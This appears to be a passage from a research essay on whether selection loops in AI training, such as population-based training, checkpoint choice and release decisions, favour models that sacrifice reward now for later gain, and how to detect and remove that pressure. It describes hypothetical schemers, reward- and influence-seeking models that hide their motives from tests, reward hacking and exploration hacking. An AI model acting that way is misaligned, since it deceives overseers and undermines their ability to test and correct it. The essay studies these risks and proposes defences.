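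Selection also needs differences in score. Early in the harder tasks, all the agents scored close to zero, so selection would have amounted to random copying. EPO therefore waits until the gap between the best and worst agents exceeds a set fraction of the median score. In terms of the Price equation, fitness then has some chance of varying with a trait.

Both loops in these experiments optimised the same score, so the results show that selection can add a great deal to gradient descent, but not that it can preserve a habit that gradient descent is removing. A direct test would record, at every comparison, how much selection and gradient descent had each strengthened or weakened a particular habit.

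### Habits on which gradient descent is nearly neutral

The Price equation also suggests a reply to Carlsmith. Selection may be much weaker than gradient descent overall and still determine what happens to a habit that gradient descent hardly affects. If cooperating barely reduces reward in the present episode, the inner loop will do little to remove it, and the effects of weak but steady selection in the outer loop can accumulate.

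An appendix to the paper by Krueger and colleagues provides a way to calculate how strong selection is compared with gradient descent. They write the reward in the past-self dilemma as s + βc − ½, where β controls how cooperating affects the present reward. In the main experiments β was −½, so cooperating reduced the present reward. At β = 0 cooperating has no effect on it, and above 0 cooperating increases it. They used these easier versions as baselines, to help distinguish a systematic bias towards cooperation from randomness or trouble with the optimisation.

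The next table uses the exponential copying rule and the same population as before, with an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1.

| Cost of cooperating now | Rise from selection per comparison | Fall from the inner loop per interval | αT at which they cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.0044 | αT/32 | 0.14 |
| **0.05** | 0.0087 | αT/320 | 2.8 |
| **0.005** | 0.0092 | αT/3,200 | 29 |

Cutting the cost from 0.5 to 0.05 weakens the inner loop tenfold. It also doubles the effect of selection, because cooperators lose less in the round that PBT scores. At a cost of 0.005 and a learning rate of 0.01, selection would keep pace with gradient descent at intervals of up to about 2,900 rounds. The outer loop still uses less than one bit per comparison.

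The result depends on the copying rule. Under the exact 20% rule with a single reward as the score, the order of the four outcomes stays the same however little reward is lost by cooperating. A large population with this spread would show no rise in cooperation until that loss was exactly zero.

A bigger difficulty is that agents in real training differ in many ways besides the habit in question. Suppose the learners also varied in skill, which gave their scores a standard deviation of 5 points. By the bell-curve estimate, a comparison under the 20% rule would then raise cooperation by only about 0.0006 in the original dilemma, and the two loops would balance at αT of about 0.02. Skill would almost entirely determine which agents were copied. In a small population, the most skilled agents might also happen to be unusually cooperative or unusually selfish, and copying them would spread that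 habit whether or not it helped.

A habit can also drift when the gradient is neutral. If cooperating carries no penalty, each update in the dilemma still moves p up or down at random. At a learning rate of 0.1, these movements add up to about 0.06 per learner over 100 rounds. They largely cancel across 1,000 learners, whose average drifts by only about 0.002 per interval, well below the gain from selection. The average of ten learners would typically drift by 0.02, so the effect of selection would become clear only after several comparisons. In a large network, updates that improve other abilities also change the weights that a habit depends on, which may move the habit much further than selection or random drift would.

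## Do outer loops push present-day AI systems towards cross-episode goals?

Few developers train language models with PBT. Xu and colleagues write that it "has seen little use" in post-training, when developers adapt a model that has already learned to predict text. Researchers more often run one training job, look at the result, change the settings and run another. That is also an outer loop, as is choosing which saved version of a model to release. Whether these loops favour cross-episode optimisation depends on what each one copies and scores, and on whether anything carries over from the episodes in which a model trains to the ones that determine whether developers keep it.

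### The outer loops in use

| Outer loop | What it copies | What it usually scores |
|---|---|---|
| **PBT on a language model** | Weights and settings | Accuracy on held-out tasks |
| **Hyperparameter sweep** | Settings only | Loss or accuracy on held-out data |
| **Choice of checkpoint** | Weights | Benchmarks, sometimes with trial use and personal judgement |
| **Choice of method** | Ideas and code | Experimental results |
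| **Choice of model to release or build on** | Weights, sometimes blended | A mixture of benchmarks, safety tests and commercial needs |
| **Automated search over agents** | The code around a language model | Benchmarks |

The main run by Xu and colleagues on logic puzzles had eight learners, 82 replacements and 204 random changes of settings. Fitness was accuracy on 229 held-out puzzles. A replaced learner copied a better one's weights and, on average, half of its settings. Copying weights alone greatly improved accuracy among learners that began with poor settings. They averaged 40.9% on the test puzzles late in training when they trained separately, and 70.1% when they could copy one another's weights but never change their settings.

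Each puzzle starts fresh, so a learner can't make a later puzzle easier by failing an earlier one. But in three of the four sets of tasks, training began with a replay buffer, a store of tasks to repeat. A task entered the buffer when the model solved it on some attempts but not others. It left once the model solved it on every attempt, or failed every attempt too many times in a row. The model's results affected what it practised next, which is a form of carry-over.

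The post about 100 hypothetical stamp collectors describes a similar case, in which a language model might do worse early on to see easier documents later. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the held-out tasks stayed the same, so easier practice would not have raised fitness directly. Failing on purpose could have raised fitness only if the extra practice made the model better at those tasks. They report accuracy and task completion, which would not reveal whether a model was failing on purpose.

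A hyperparameter sweep has less scope to favour sacrifice. It passes on only the chosen values, so it can favour sacrifice only through a setting that changes what the inner loop rewards, such as a discount factor. *Depth Memory* (2026), a paper on the design of language models, tried up to four learning rates for each design and selected one by its loss on held-out text. Xu and colleagues searched a much longer list of settings, but it contains no discount factor either.

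Choosing a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, copies the weights themselves. *PragReST* (2026) saved one after every update and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out questions. Those questions were graded with the same rule that supplied the training reward, so the outer loop had no separate objective. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes saving a checkpoint every 250 million tokens during one stage of training and choosing the one that best balanced finding details in long texts with writing good Japanese.

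Other choices depend on more than benchmark scores. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens the text given to coding agents. Its developers compared the last five checkpoints on 100 held-out pieces of text, then released the one from step 2,000 because it alone passed four tests on real work. They warn that a reader who repeats the published comparison will choose step 2,200 instead.

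*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, reports that the developers wrote their selection rule in advance. The rule required a checkpoint to translate about as well as an earlier version, use tools at least as well, and pass every test about its own identity and about users in crisis. No checkpoint qualified. The developers then waived one failure, in which the model accepted a user's false claim that it had earlier called itself Gemma, and the first author made the final choice.

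Choosing between checkpoints by benchmark score gives little advantage to a model that gives up reward in one episode to gain more in later ones. Checkpoints from a single run are successive stages of one model, so choosing between them is mostly a matter of when to stop training. Each benchmark question also starts afresh, whatever happened in training. However, a habit that the chosen checkpoint happens to have can last, because gradient descent may do nothing further to remove it.

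A chosen checkpoint can also become the starting point for more training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares a single checkpoint with averages of several, known as merges. Seven merges ranked higher across four measures, but the developers trained the single checkpoint further on long texts. The final model in *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) is a merge of three checkpoints, weighted 30%, 30% and 40%. Merging preserves behaviour less faithfully than PBT does, since a habit present in only one of the three checkpoints may not survive.

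*SimMerge* (2026) says that language-model development now produces thousands of fine-tuned checkpoints. But these cover many tasks and languages, so most are not alternatives to one another. The choices described above involved a handful of candidates, or a series of versions from one run. We cannot tell from them how many models a leading company compares before a major release, or on what basis it chooses between them.

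Carry-over is easier to imagine after release. The code and documents a deployed model writes, and the habits its users form, may affect later conversations. If a company chose its next model by how much customers had used each candidate over several months, it would be scoring all those conversations together. It could then choose a model that pleased customers less at first but made them more dependent on it later.

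Researchers also keep training methods that work and drop those that don't. Xu and colleagues tuned the starting settings for their main experiments by hand over successive trial runs, so an informal outer loop came before the formal one. This kind of selection is the hardest to document, because a paper may not report every idea the researchers tried. A new model trained with a successful method can inherit an earlier model's habits only through the method, the data or the starting weights.

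### Searches that score later generations

Some automated searches come closer to rewarding sacrifice. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The search begins with one agent and keeps an archive of that agent's working descendants. In each round, the search picks parents, which analyse their results and write modified versions of themselves. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of children it already has.

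*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the search ran for 80 rounds and tested new agents in stages, on 10, then 50, then 200 tasks. An agent that scores half as well as another with the same number of children is about half as likely to become a parent. The archive keeps weaker agents, whereas PBT can overwrite them with better ones, so a change that lowers the score at first has longer to prove useful.

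A later method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, goes further by choosing the next agent to develop based on the performance of a parent and all its descendants (*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, 2026). Suppose agent A solves 50% of the tasks and its two children solve 52% and 53%. Agent B solves only 45%, but its children solve 58% and 60%. On a simple average over each family, B leads by 54.3% to 51.7%, although A itself scores higher than B. The method's designers wanted this effect, because a good benchmark score does not guarantee that an agent is good at producing better successors.

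If we call each generation an episode, this search can favour cross-episode optimisation, because children inherit their parents' code. But the search could favour a system merely because its code is tidy and easy to improve, even if the system has no aims for its descendants.

Xu and colleagues also tried letting a language-model agent decide which learners to copy and change. In their preliminary experiments, these systems were fragile and very sensitive to the choice of agent and prompt.

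### Are the informal loops too weak to matter?

Carlsmith considers the weakest outer loops while estimating the chance of scheming, in which an AI system performs well in training to gain power for itself or other AI systems later. One is "grad student descent", in which researchers try different learning algorithms and select the best. Another is a slower process in which models become more common when their tendencies spread effectively, and these tendencies may include long-term optimisation. He thinks both are generally weak enough compared with gradient descent to ignore for this purpose.

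The post about stamp collectors reaches a less certain conclusion. It treats hyperparameter tuning as an informal outer loop that could favour cross-episode behaviour just as a formal one could. It says that selection through tuning may be fairly weak and act on fewer agents, but that it is unclear whether the selection is too weak to have this effect, and it recommends experiments.

The documented cases support Carlsmith's view of sweeps and checkpoint selection. Picking one of four learning rates supplies at most 2 bits, and picking one of five checkpoints at most 2.3. Those bits could still matter if they all selected for willingness to sacrifice, but benchmarks mostly measure skill. The lack of carry-over is a better reason to discount these loops than their weakness, because without carry-over even very strong selection can't reward sacrifice.

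The argument is less convincing for release decisions. Developers often test directly for unwanted behaviour in each new model, and may reject or retrain the model because of what they find. A disposition that affects whether a model passes could be under much stronger selection than one that slightly changes a benchmark score.

### What selection for release could favour

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a way to predict an AI system's motives from the process that selected its behaviour. It concerns cognitive patterns, which are any parts of the system's processing that help determine its actions. A pattern's fitness is how much it influences behaviour once the system is in use. This includes everything that contributes to that influence, such as gradient updates, tests and the developers' decision to release the system.

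Mallen developed the idea a month later in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation). He describes three kinds of motive that could all produce highly fit behaviour:

- **Fitness-seekers** want to be selected, or want something that leads almost directly to selection, such as reward.
- **Schemers** want something that selection would make possible, such as long-term power, and seek selection as a means to it.
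- **Kludges** are collections of narrower drives that happen to work in training, such as flattering users or writing a test's expected answers into a program.

These motives can lead to almost the same actions during training, so selection on behaviour alone does not determine which one a model ends up with. Mallen thinks simplicity could favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because each has one goal that applies in every situation. A schemer also has to work out that being selected serves its long-term goal. If training never requires that extra step, it may fade and leave a fitness-seeker. Mallen stresses that fitness-seekers are far from certain to arise.

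Fitness-seekers can differ in how far ahead they look. One might want reward for the current episode, while another might care only about the return on its current action, meaning the discounted sum of the present reward and all later ones. If a language model gets one reward at the end of its answer and training applies no discount, every action in the answer has the same return, so both motives lead to the same behaviour. Neither motive gives the model a reason to give up reward in the present episode for the sake of a later one.

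The episode may be longer than it seems, though. Mallen defines it as the set of actions that share a reward, which is close to Carlsmith's incentivized episode. If developers give one reward for work spread over several conversations, those conversations form one episode. But if a model answers a question and then gets a separate reward for checking its answer, the answer and the check are different episodes within one conversation.

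The third motive, which Mallen calls influence-seeking, does extend across episodes. An influence-seeker wants to be the system that does the work after release, and will give up reward if that helps. Suppose developers offer a model real control over its own reward inside an isolated computer, and truthfully explain the setup. A model that wants reward now will probably take as much as it can if it believes them. An influence-seeker will decline, because taking the reward might lead the developers to reject it. The release decision acts as an outer loop, since it favours a model that gave up reward in an earlier episode.

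Mallen's main worry is that developers who remove the motives they can see may be left with ones they can't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 100 candidates, 20 seek reward, two seek influence and 78 have neither motive, and that tests catch 90% of the reward-seekers and none of the influence-seekers. If developers discard every candidate the tests catch, the remaining 82 include two reward-seekers and two influence-seekers. The share with a bad motive has fallen from 22% to about 5%, but half of those are now influence-seekers, which the tests miss.

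Now suppose that none of the candidates is safe, and that 90 seek reward and ten seek influence. The same tests leave nine reward-seekers and ten influence-seekers, so any model the developers release has a bad motive, and slightly more than half of the time it is influence-seeking. Testing therefore helps greatly when training produces safe candidates, but can give false reassurance when it doesn't.

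Training against failed tests is riskier than discarding the models that fail, because it may create motives that no candidate had. A model punished for taking the offered reward might learn to disbelieve such offers or to hide what it wants. Mallen argues that keeping the tests out of training is not enough, since developers may keep changing the training process until the test results look good. If competition is intense, they may have to choose between releasing a model with visible faults, training harder against the warning signs, or falling behind.

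Developers can also respond by correcting the reward. When Xu and colleagues prepared their logic puzzles, they found that the program that marked two number games accepted operations the rules did not allow, so a model could score points by cheating. They fixed the program, which removed this incentive. If they had only rejected models that visibly cheated, models that cheated undetected would still have had an advantage.

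A model that planned to influence its own future would have to consider which loop it faced. If developers copy the highest-scoring model whole, everything in it survives, so the model should score as highly as it can. Gradient descent instead strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded actions. Under gradient descent, a model that wanted to preserve a particular value might therefore try to earn reward only by acting on that value, even if its total reward fell.

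The behavioural selection model leaves out processes that may matter more than selection. A co-author later wrote that the most important omission is an AI system's reflection on its own motives, which might be the main cause of the motives it ends up with. The model also ignores many specific ways a motive can arise. The co-author expects cultural processes to become important as well, because AI systems that share memories, communicate or keep learning after release could pass motives to one another. He compares this to people, who get many of their motives from culture rather than from selection among their ancestors.

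These arguments describe what could happen, and the post on fitness-seekers reports no experiment in which selecting against reward-seekers produced influence-seekers. Mallen expects an influence-seeker to care mainly about the period over which selection acts, such as the time until release. An interest in power decades later would be more typical of a schemer, though he worries that influence-seekers might develop longer-term goals on reflection.

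### Faults in the objective and faults in what the model learned

Hubinger classifies cross-episode behaviour by its source. If developers use population-based training (PBT) or something similar, and this rewards performance across episodes, the problem is in the objective, and he calls it a failure of outer alignment. If they use ordinary training without such a reward and the model still optimises across episodes, the problem is in what the model learned, which is a failure of inner alignment. He finds the second case quite plausible, because agents that care about later episodes may be simpler or easier for training to find.

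Under this division, an informal loop can also create a faulty objective. A company that keeps whichever model has pleased customers most over six months is rewarding performance over those six months, even if it calls each conversation an episode. Changing how the company compares models would remove that reward, but it would not help if the model had picked up a long-term goal in ordinary training.

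In the discussion where Hubinger drew this distinction, someone objected that gradient descent should remove such goals. If some of a model's weights control how far ahead it looks, and looking past the episode lowers present reward, training should adjust those weights until the model stops looking past it. Hubinger replied that current reinforcement learning applies a discount factor within an episode but nothing comparable between episodes. An agent whose actions have real-world effects after the episode officially ends may naturally generalise by continuing to discount at the same rate past that point.

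Each of them is right under different conditions. A myopic policy gradient discourages a long-term goal only when the goal lowers present reward. The objection therefore holds if training often offers chances to give up reward now for reward later, but the goal may survive if such chances are rare.

Carlsmith considers how cross-episode goals might arise without direct pressure. A model that tries to solve a maths problem may want it solved, with no time limit. If the model has five minutes, this goal will usually lead to the same work as wanting a solution within five minutes. But the model might instead spend the five minutes writing a letter urging mathematicians to solve the problem within the next century. The letter would earn no reward, so training would discourage the long-term goal in cases where it changed the model's behaviour.

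A cross-episode goal might form before the model understands that it is in training. An agent that came to want gold coins for all time, for example, might later discover that training can change it, and decide to perform well until training is over. The goal might also form after the model understands its situation, for example if a scientific assistant became curious about the whole universe. Carlsmith adds that a model might measure time in simulation steps or conversation tokens rather than as people do, so its idea of when a task ends may not match the designers' episode.

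Gradient descent might favour a long-term goal because of its effect on present reward. Suppose a model has a goal that its training does not reward, and performs slightly worse because of it. If the model came to care about what happens after training, it would have a reason to perform as well as possible now to avoid being changed, and its reward would rise. Carlsmith separates this route from the others since the goal would arise specifically because it leads the model to seek reward strategically.

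For comparison, he points out that some people care about what happens a trillion years from now, although evolution has been running for only a few billion years and can't have selected for effects that distant. So a selection process can produce aims that extend beyond anything it has scored, though we can't infer from this example how often gradient descent does so. None of these routes needs an outer loop, so finding a cross-episode goal in a model would not by itself show that selection between models had caused it.

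### Habits or plans

Selection for behaviour that helps later episodes does not necessarily produce an agent that wants to help later episodes. In the discussion of the 100 stamp collectors, one commenter expected selection to produce only habits that had brought in stamps before. Another replied that an agent that plans would outcompete one that relies on such habits, because it could predict that an old method was about to stop working and change course, while the agent relying on habits would have to lose stamps first.

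The original commenter answered that planning wins only under certain conditions, such as the agent estimating each outcome's value accurately enough. The other commenter thought these conditions were easier to meet than they sounded, or applied just as much to agents that don't plan. He gave the Go programs AlphaZero and MuZero as examples of successful planning. Both search through possible future moves, and they beat every program he knew of that didn't.

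We can see when each would win by changing the past-self dilemma. Suppose the designers alternate long periods under the usual rule with equally long periods in which cooperating takes 1 point from the next round's reward instead of adding it. Suppose also that each agent can see which rule applies. Ignoring the round just after each switch, the average rewards are:

| Agent | Usual rule | Reversed rule | Average of both |
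|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| **Always defects** | −½ | −½ | −½ |
| **Cooperates only when it helps later** | 0 | −½ | −¼ |

Under the usual rule alone, the agent that always cooperates gets as much reward as the one that adapts, so selection does not favour a planner. If the rule keeps changing, selection on average reward favours the agent that adapts. But even that agent may not be planning, because after enough changes, selection could produce a separate habit for each of the two rules.

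To distinguish a habit from a plan, researchers would need to test the agent on a change it had never seen in training. They could tell a trained agent that the rule had been reversed, or let it see the effect once, then watch its next few choices without updating its weights. A planner that understood the change would stop cooperating almost at once, whereas a habit would continue until further training or selection removed it. Psychologists use similar tests on animals, since an animal that has learned how its surroundings work can change its behaviour after a single new experience.

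Researchers could also offer the agent an unfamiliar way to give up reward now for a benefit in a later episode. If it accepted the trade when the later benefit was real and refused when the benefit was cancelled, that would be evidence of a cross-episode goal. An agent that planned only for the present episode would refuse both times. This test works only if the agent understands and believes what it is told, and does not try to hide its aims.

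We cannot tell from the training method which kind of agent has emerged. AlphaGo as a whole plans its moves, but the network inside it that suggests moves can work without looking ahead. Conversely, researchers found that a network trained only to predict Othello moves had built an internal model of the board. A language model trained without any explicit planning procedure might likewise learn to plan, and selection could favour that model if planning raised its score.

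The difference affects how a model behaves in new situations. A model that has learned a kludge, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program, is unlikely to find very different ways of getting reward, whereas a model that optimises for reward itself might look for any available method, including ones that never appeared in training.

None of the experiments described so far shows a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) acquiring a cross-episode goal through an outer loop. The learners in the past-self dilemma were too simple to have goals, and the experiments with populations of commercial language models did not change the models' weights. Xu and colleagues did select among the weights of small language models, but either a cross-episode goal or ordinary skill could explain the scores they report. To settle the question for a frontier model, researchers would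 have to compare how versions trained with and without the outer loop respond to a delayed benefit that neither has encountered before.

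## How can the pressure be detected and removed?

Reading the training set-up closely is the easiest way to look for pressure towards cross-episode optimisation. Carlsmith thinks this should, at least in theory, reveal many if not all of the relevant incentives, though experiments also seem important to him.

*MONA* (2025), a paper on training agents to optimise only one step ahead, relies on a rule that makes such a reading more systematic. The rule uses a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to the quantity that training optimises. In the past-self dilemma, one chain runs from the present move through the next round's state to the next round's reward. This chain doesn't reach the objective of the myopic inner loop, which optimises only the present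 reward, but it does reach the fitness score of an outer loop that scores the next round.

*MONA* uses the rule to prove that its agents have no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all of them. The proof covers steps within an episode, not selection between agents. If a developer trained a population of these agents and copied whichever did best in a later round, the diagram would contain a chain that the proof leaves out.

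A chain of arrows shows that an incentive is present, but researchers have to run a particular training method to find out whether it reveals the incentive.

### Designing a test

A suitable test environment, such as the past-self dilemma, lets the agent give up a little reward in one episode to gain more in the next. Researchers train an inner learner in this environment with and without selection, keeping the rewards and the learning algorithm the same. If the sacrifice becomes common only with selection, they have good evidence that selection caused it.

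A test needs to cover several intervals and population sizes. Krueger and colleagues found that PBT often produced cooperation in large populations with short intervals, so a test with only ten learners and a long interval could have missed the problem. Varying the interval also helps identify the cause. If learners sacrifice immediate reward even at an interval of one round, the outer loop's longer horizon can't explain it.

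The two conditions should also use matching random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random draws. Otherwise, one condition might begin with more cooperative agents by luck. Many runs are still needed, because chance also affects how each run develops. If a learner fails in a third of its runs, as the myopic Q-learner did, the chance of seeing no failures is about 30% with three runs and less than 2% with ten. With PBT, each population counts as one run, since its members copy one another.

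Two more controls would make the result easier to interpret. The first copies agents at random, as Pilgrim and colleagues did in their arithmetic market, to show how much of the change comes from copying alone. The second draws each round's starting state at random, so that cooperating still lowers the agent's immediate reward by ½ but brings no later benefit. An agent that cooperates just as often in this version is not responding to the benefit. Its learning rate may be so low that its policy has hardly changed since training began.

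These tests assess training methods. A finished language model may cooperate only because it imitates its training data. In the discussion of *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs*, a commenter doubted that anyone can yet distinguish a model's own behaviour from such imitation. The commenter suggested that a behaviour might be the model's own if it appears in response to a surprisingly wide range of prompts.

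### When a pass means little

An agent may pass a test because it never found the sacrifice. Suppose the sacrifice takes ten particular moves in a row, with four options at each. An agent that moves at random will complete the sequence about once in a million attempts. If no agent in the population ever completes it, the outer loop can't select for it, and the population passes whether or not the outer loop would have favoured the sacrifice.

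Krueger and colleagues give a similar example from their news site. A recommender could improve its score by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, but working out which articles would do this may be too difficult. The recommender might also have easier ways to raise its score, such as changing its current readers' interests.

Researchers can check whether the environment is too hard for the learner by training the same learner in it with an inner loop that directly rewards the sacrifice. In the past-self dilemma, a discount factor above ½ makes the inner loop reward it. If the learner still doesn't make the sacrifice, the environment is too hard for it, and a pass under PBT is not evidence that the incentive is hidden. A pass is stronger evidence if the learner does make the sacrifice in this test.

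### How context swapping works

Krueger and colleagues also proposed context swapping to remove the pressure. This method moves learners between copies of the environment, so a learner that makes a sacrifice in one copy is in another when the benefit arrives.

1. Make N copies of the environment and put one of N learners in each.
2. Let each learner observe its copy, act and collect its reward.
3. Move every learner to the next copy, and move the learner in the last copy to the first.
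4. Repeat until the interval ends, then compare the learners and copy the best as usual.

If N is larger than the interval T, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison.

Suppose five learners play the past-self dilemma, and only learner 3 cooperates. When the learners rotate, learner 2 always enters the copy that learner 3 has just left. From the second round on, their rewards are:

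| Learner | Move | Reward without swapping | Reward with swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Defects | −½ | −½ |
| **2** | Defects | −½ | ½ |
| **3** | Cooperates | 0 | −1 |
| **4** | Defects | −½ | −½ |
| **5** | Defects | −½ | −½ |

Swapping leaves the total of the five rewards at −2 but gives the benefit of cooperating to a competitor. The cooperator drops from first place to last, so PBT overwrites it with learner 2, a defector, instead of copying it.

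Swapping can have a large effect. In the earlier population of 1,000, half the learners cooperated 90% of the time and half 10%, and one round of copying raised the number of cooperative learners to about 607. With swapping, and the two kinds mixed at random in the rotation, the number would instead fall to about 340. About 250 learners would earn the top reward of ½, 225 of them from the defecting half, and another 250 would earn −1, 225 of them from the cooperative half. Selection would then favour defection, as the inner loop does.

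### How well context swapping worked

In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in learners trained without PBT. Swapping also worked when Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer loop that used gradients.

The main exception was in small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one round, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues do not explain this result, but chance may be responsible. Repeated copying soon leaves ten learners with almost the same policy, and at an interval of one the inner loop has had few updates to change it. If that policy happens to be fairly cooperative, selection can no longer remove the cooperation. PBT may also have slowed the inner loop by lowering the learning rate. Repeating the test with a fixed learning rate would show whether this matters.

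Swapping also worked on the Q-learners, which had no outer loop. Each learner now inherited a state set by another learner's move, so none of them came to cooperate most of the time.

In the recommender simulation, swapping had no useful effect. With PBT, the readers and their interests changed about as fast and as far as before. Without PBT, swapping mainly made it harder for the recommenders to learn. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the readers of different copies become less alike over time, so a recommender that has adapted to one audience may make the wrong recommendations when it is swapped to another.

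Another, simpler reason may be that swapping removes only the later benefit of an action, while showing readers what they already like brings a benefit in the present round.

The method also assumes that the copies don't affect one another. Developers can copy a simulated game, but not a real audience. If they divided the audience into N groups instead, people in different groups could still talk to each other.

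Even where the copies are separate, swapping turns the past-self dilemma into an ordinary social dilemma, in which a sacrifice benefits other agents. Anything that makes selection favour cooperation in that social dilemma could make learners sacrifice again. For example, if the outer loop scored all N learners as a group, a group of cooperators would beat a group of defectors, however the learners moved around.

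### Cutting other kinds of carry-over

Other measures work on different kinds of carry-over, and each leaves some of it in place.

| Measure | What it cuts | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Resetting the environment and clearing memory** | World state and the agent's own records | Weights, co-players' habits, skill ratings, stores of practice tasks |
| **Scoring on fresh, independent rounds** | The effect of inherited states on fitness | Changes in the agent's own weights |
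| **Copying settings but not weights** | Direct inheritance of a learned habit | Settings that change what the inner loop rewards |
| **Selecting less often** | The number of chances to copy a habit | Sacrifices that pay off within the longer interval |
| **Selecting among fewer agents** | The supply of unusually cooperative agents | Habits that spread by luck |

Resetting is simpler than swapping where it is possible. If the state in the past-self dilemma were drawn at random before each round, cooperating would only reduce immediate reward, so both loops would favour defection. But a developer has to reset everything that affects later reward, including anything outside the game, such as the ratings that decide whom an agent plays.

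Scoring agents on fresh rounds keeps carry-over out of the fitness score, even if training itself has carry-over. The developer pauses training, starts each agent from a clean state and averages its reward over many separate rounds. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* used 512 episodes per agent for each score, though to measure performance accurately rather than to prevent carry-over. In fresh rounds of the past-self dilemma, an agent that cooperated 10 percentage points more often than another would score 0.05 lower on average. With 512 rounds, the typical random error in each agent's score would be only about 0.025, so PBT would usually rank the two correctly.

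But fresh rounds don't stop an agent from giving up reward to change its own later weights. Suppose two agents each play 100 training games, and only their weights carry over from one game to the next. The first plays an easy opening and wins 60% of its games throughout. The second practises a difficult opening, winning 40% of its first 50 games and 70% of the next 50. It wins 55 training games in total, five fewer than the first. If the developer then scores both on fresh games, the second wins 70% and the first 60%, so selection favours the agent that gave up wins in training.

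In this example, the agent gives up wins to gain a useful skill, but a model could use the same opportunity to steer its own training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) studies how a language model could change how it explores during training to influence the outcome. Training on a fixed set of examples would limit this, because the model's answers could no longer change what it practised next, but they could still affect how each update changed its weights.

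Copying settings but not weights stops a habit from passing directly from one agent to another. The developer also has to fix the settings that determine the reward and the discount factor, or selection could produce the habit again through them. Discarding trained weights can hurt performance, though. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) describes a form of PBT that restarts from a blend of old and random weights. Restarting from entirely random weights and copying the old weights exactly both made performance substantially worse. A blend might also weaken an inherited habit, but the experiments measured only performance.

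Selecting less often gives the inner loop more time to remove a habit that reduces reward, but it also lets agents survive until a slower benefit arrives. A developer who lengthens the interval to remove sacrifices with quick benefits may therefore allow sacrifices whose benefits take longer to arrive.

Limiting the population to around 32 agents might avoid some of the risk without losing much performance. In preliminary experiments for *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, going from 16 to 32 agents improved performance significantly, but larger populations brought diminishing gains. Krueger and colleagues saw the most cooperation with 100 and 1,000 learners. The two papers used very different tasks, however, and the cooperation that remained among ten learners suggests that a small population isn't a complete remedy, even with swapping.

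The 2025 experiments tested how intervals and restarts affect performance, but did not measure whether agents gave up reward in one episode to gain more in another. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of context swapping on large networks, or a direct comparison of it with resets and fresh scoring.

### What the measures cost

Measures that remove unwanted sacrifice also remove useful sacrifice, such as exploration, which pays off only if something carries over.

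In the earlier example of a building with two doors, trying the uncertain door first was worthwhile because the agent could remember the result and use it. If the designers clear the agent's memory after each episode, it can't use what it found. If they move it to a different building each time, it remembers the result but can't apply it. In both cases, trying the uncertain door lowers the agent's score by 1 point on average and brings no later benefit, so training teaches the agent to take the safe door every time.

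Selecting less often means that agents doing badly stay in the population longer and use up computing time. If the intervals between selections are long enough, PBT becomes little better than training many agents separately.

Developers can limit these losses by cutting only the carry-over they don't want an agent to exploit. For example, a language model that makes three attempts at a puzzle could keep its notes between attempts, so it still has a reason to explore. The developers could then clear the notes before the next puzzle and choose between versions of the model by their scores on new puzzles. The three attempts then form one episode, and the model can't use its notes to benefit later episodes. However, it could still influence its own later weights.
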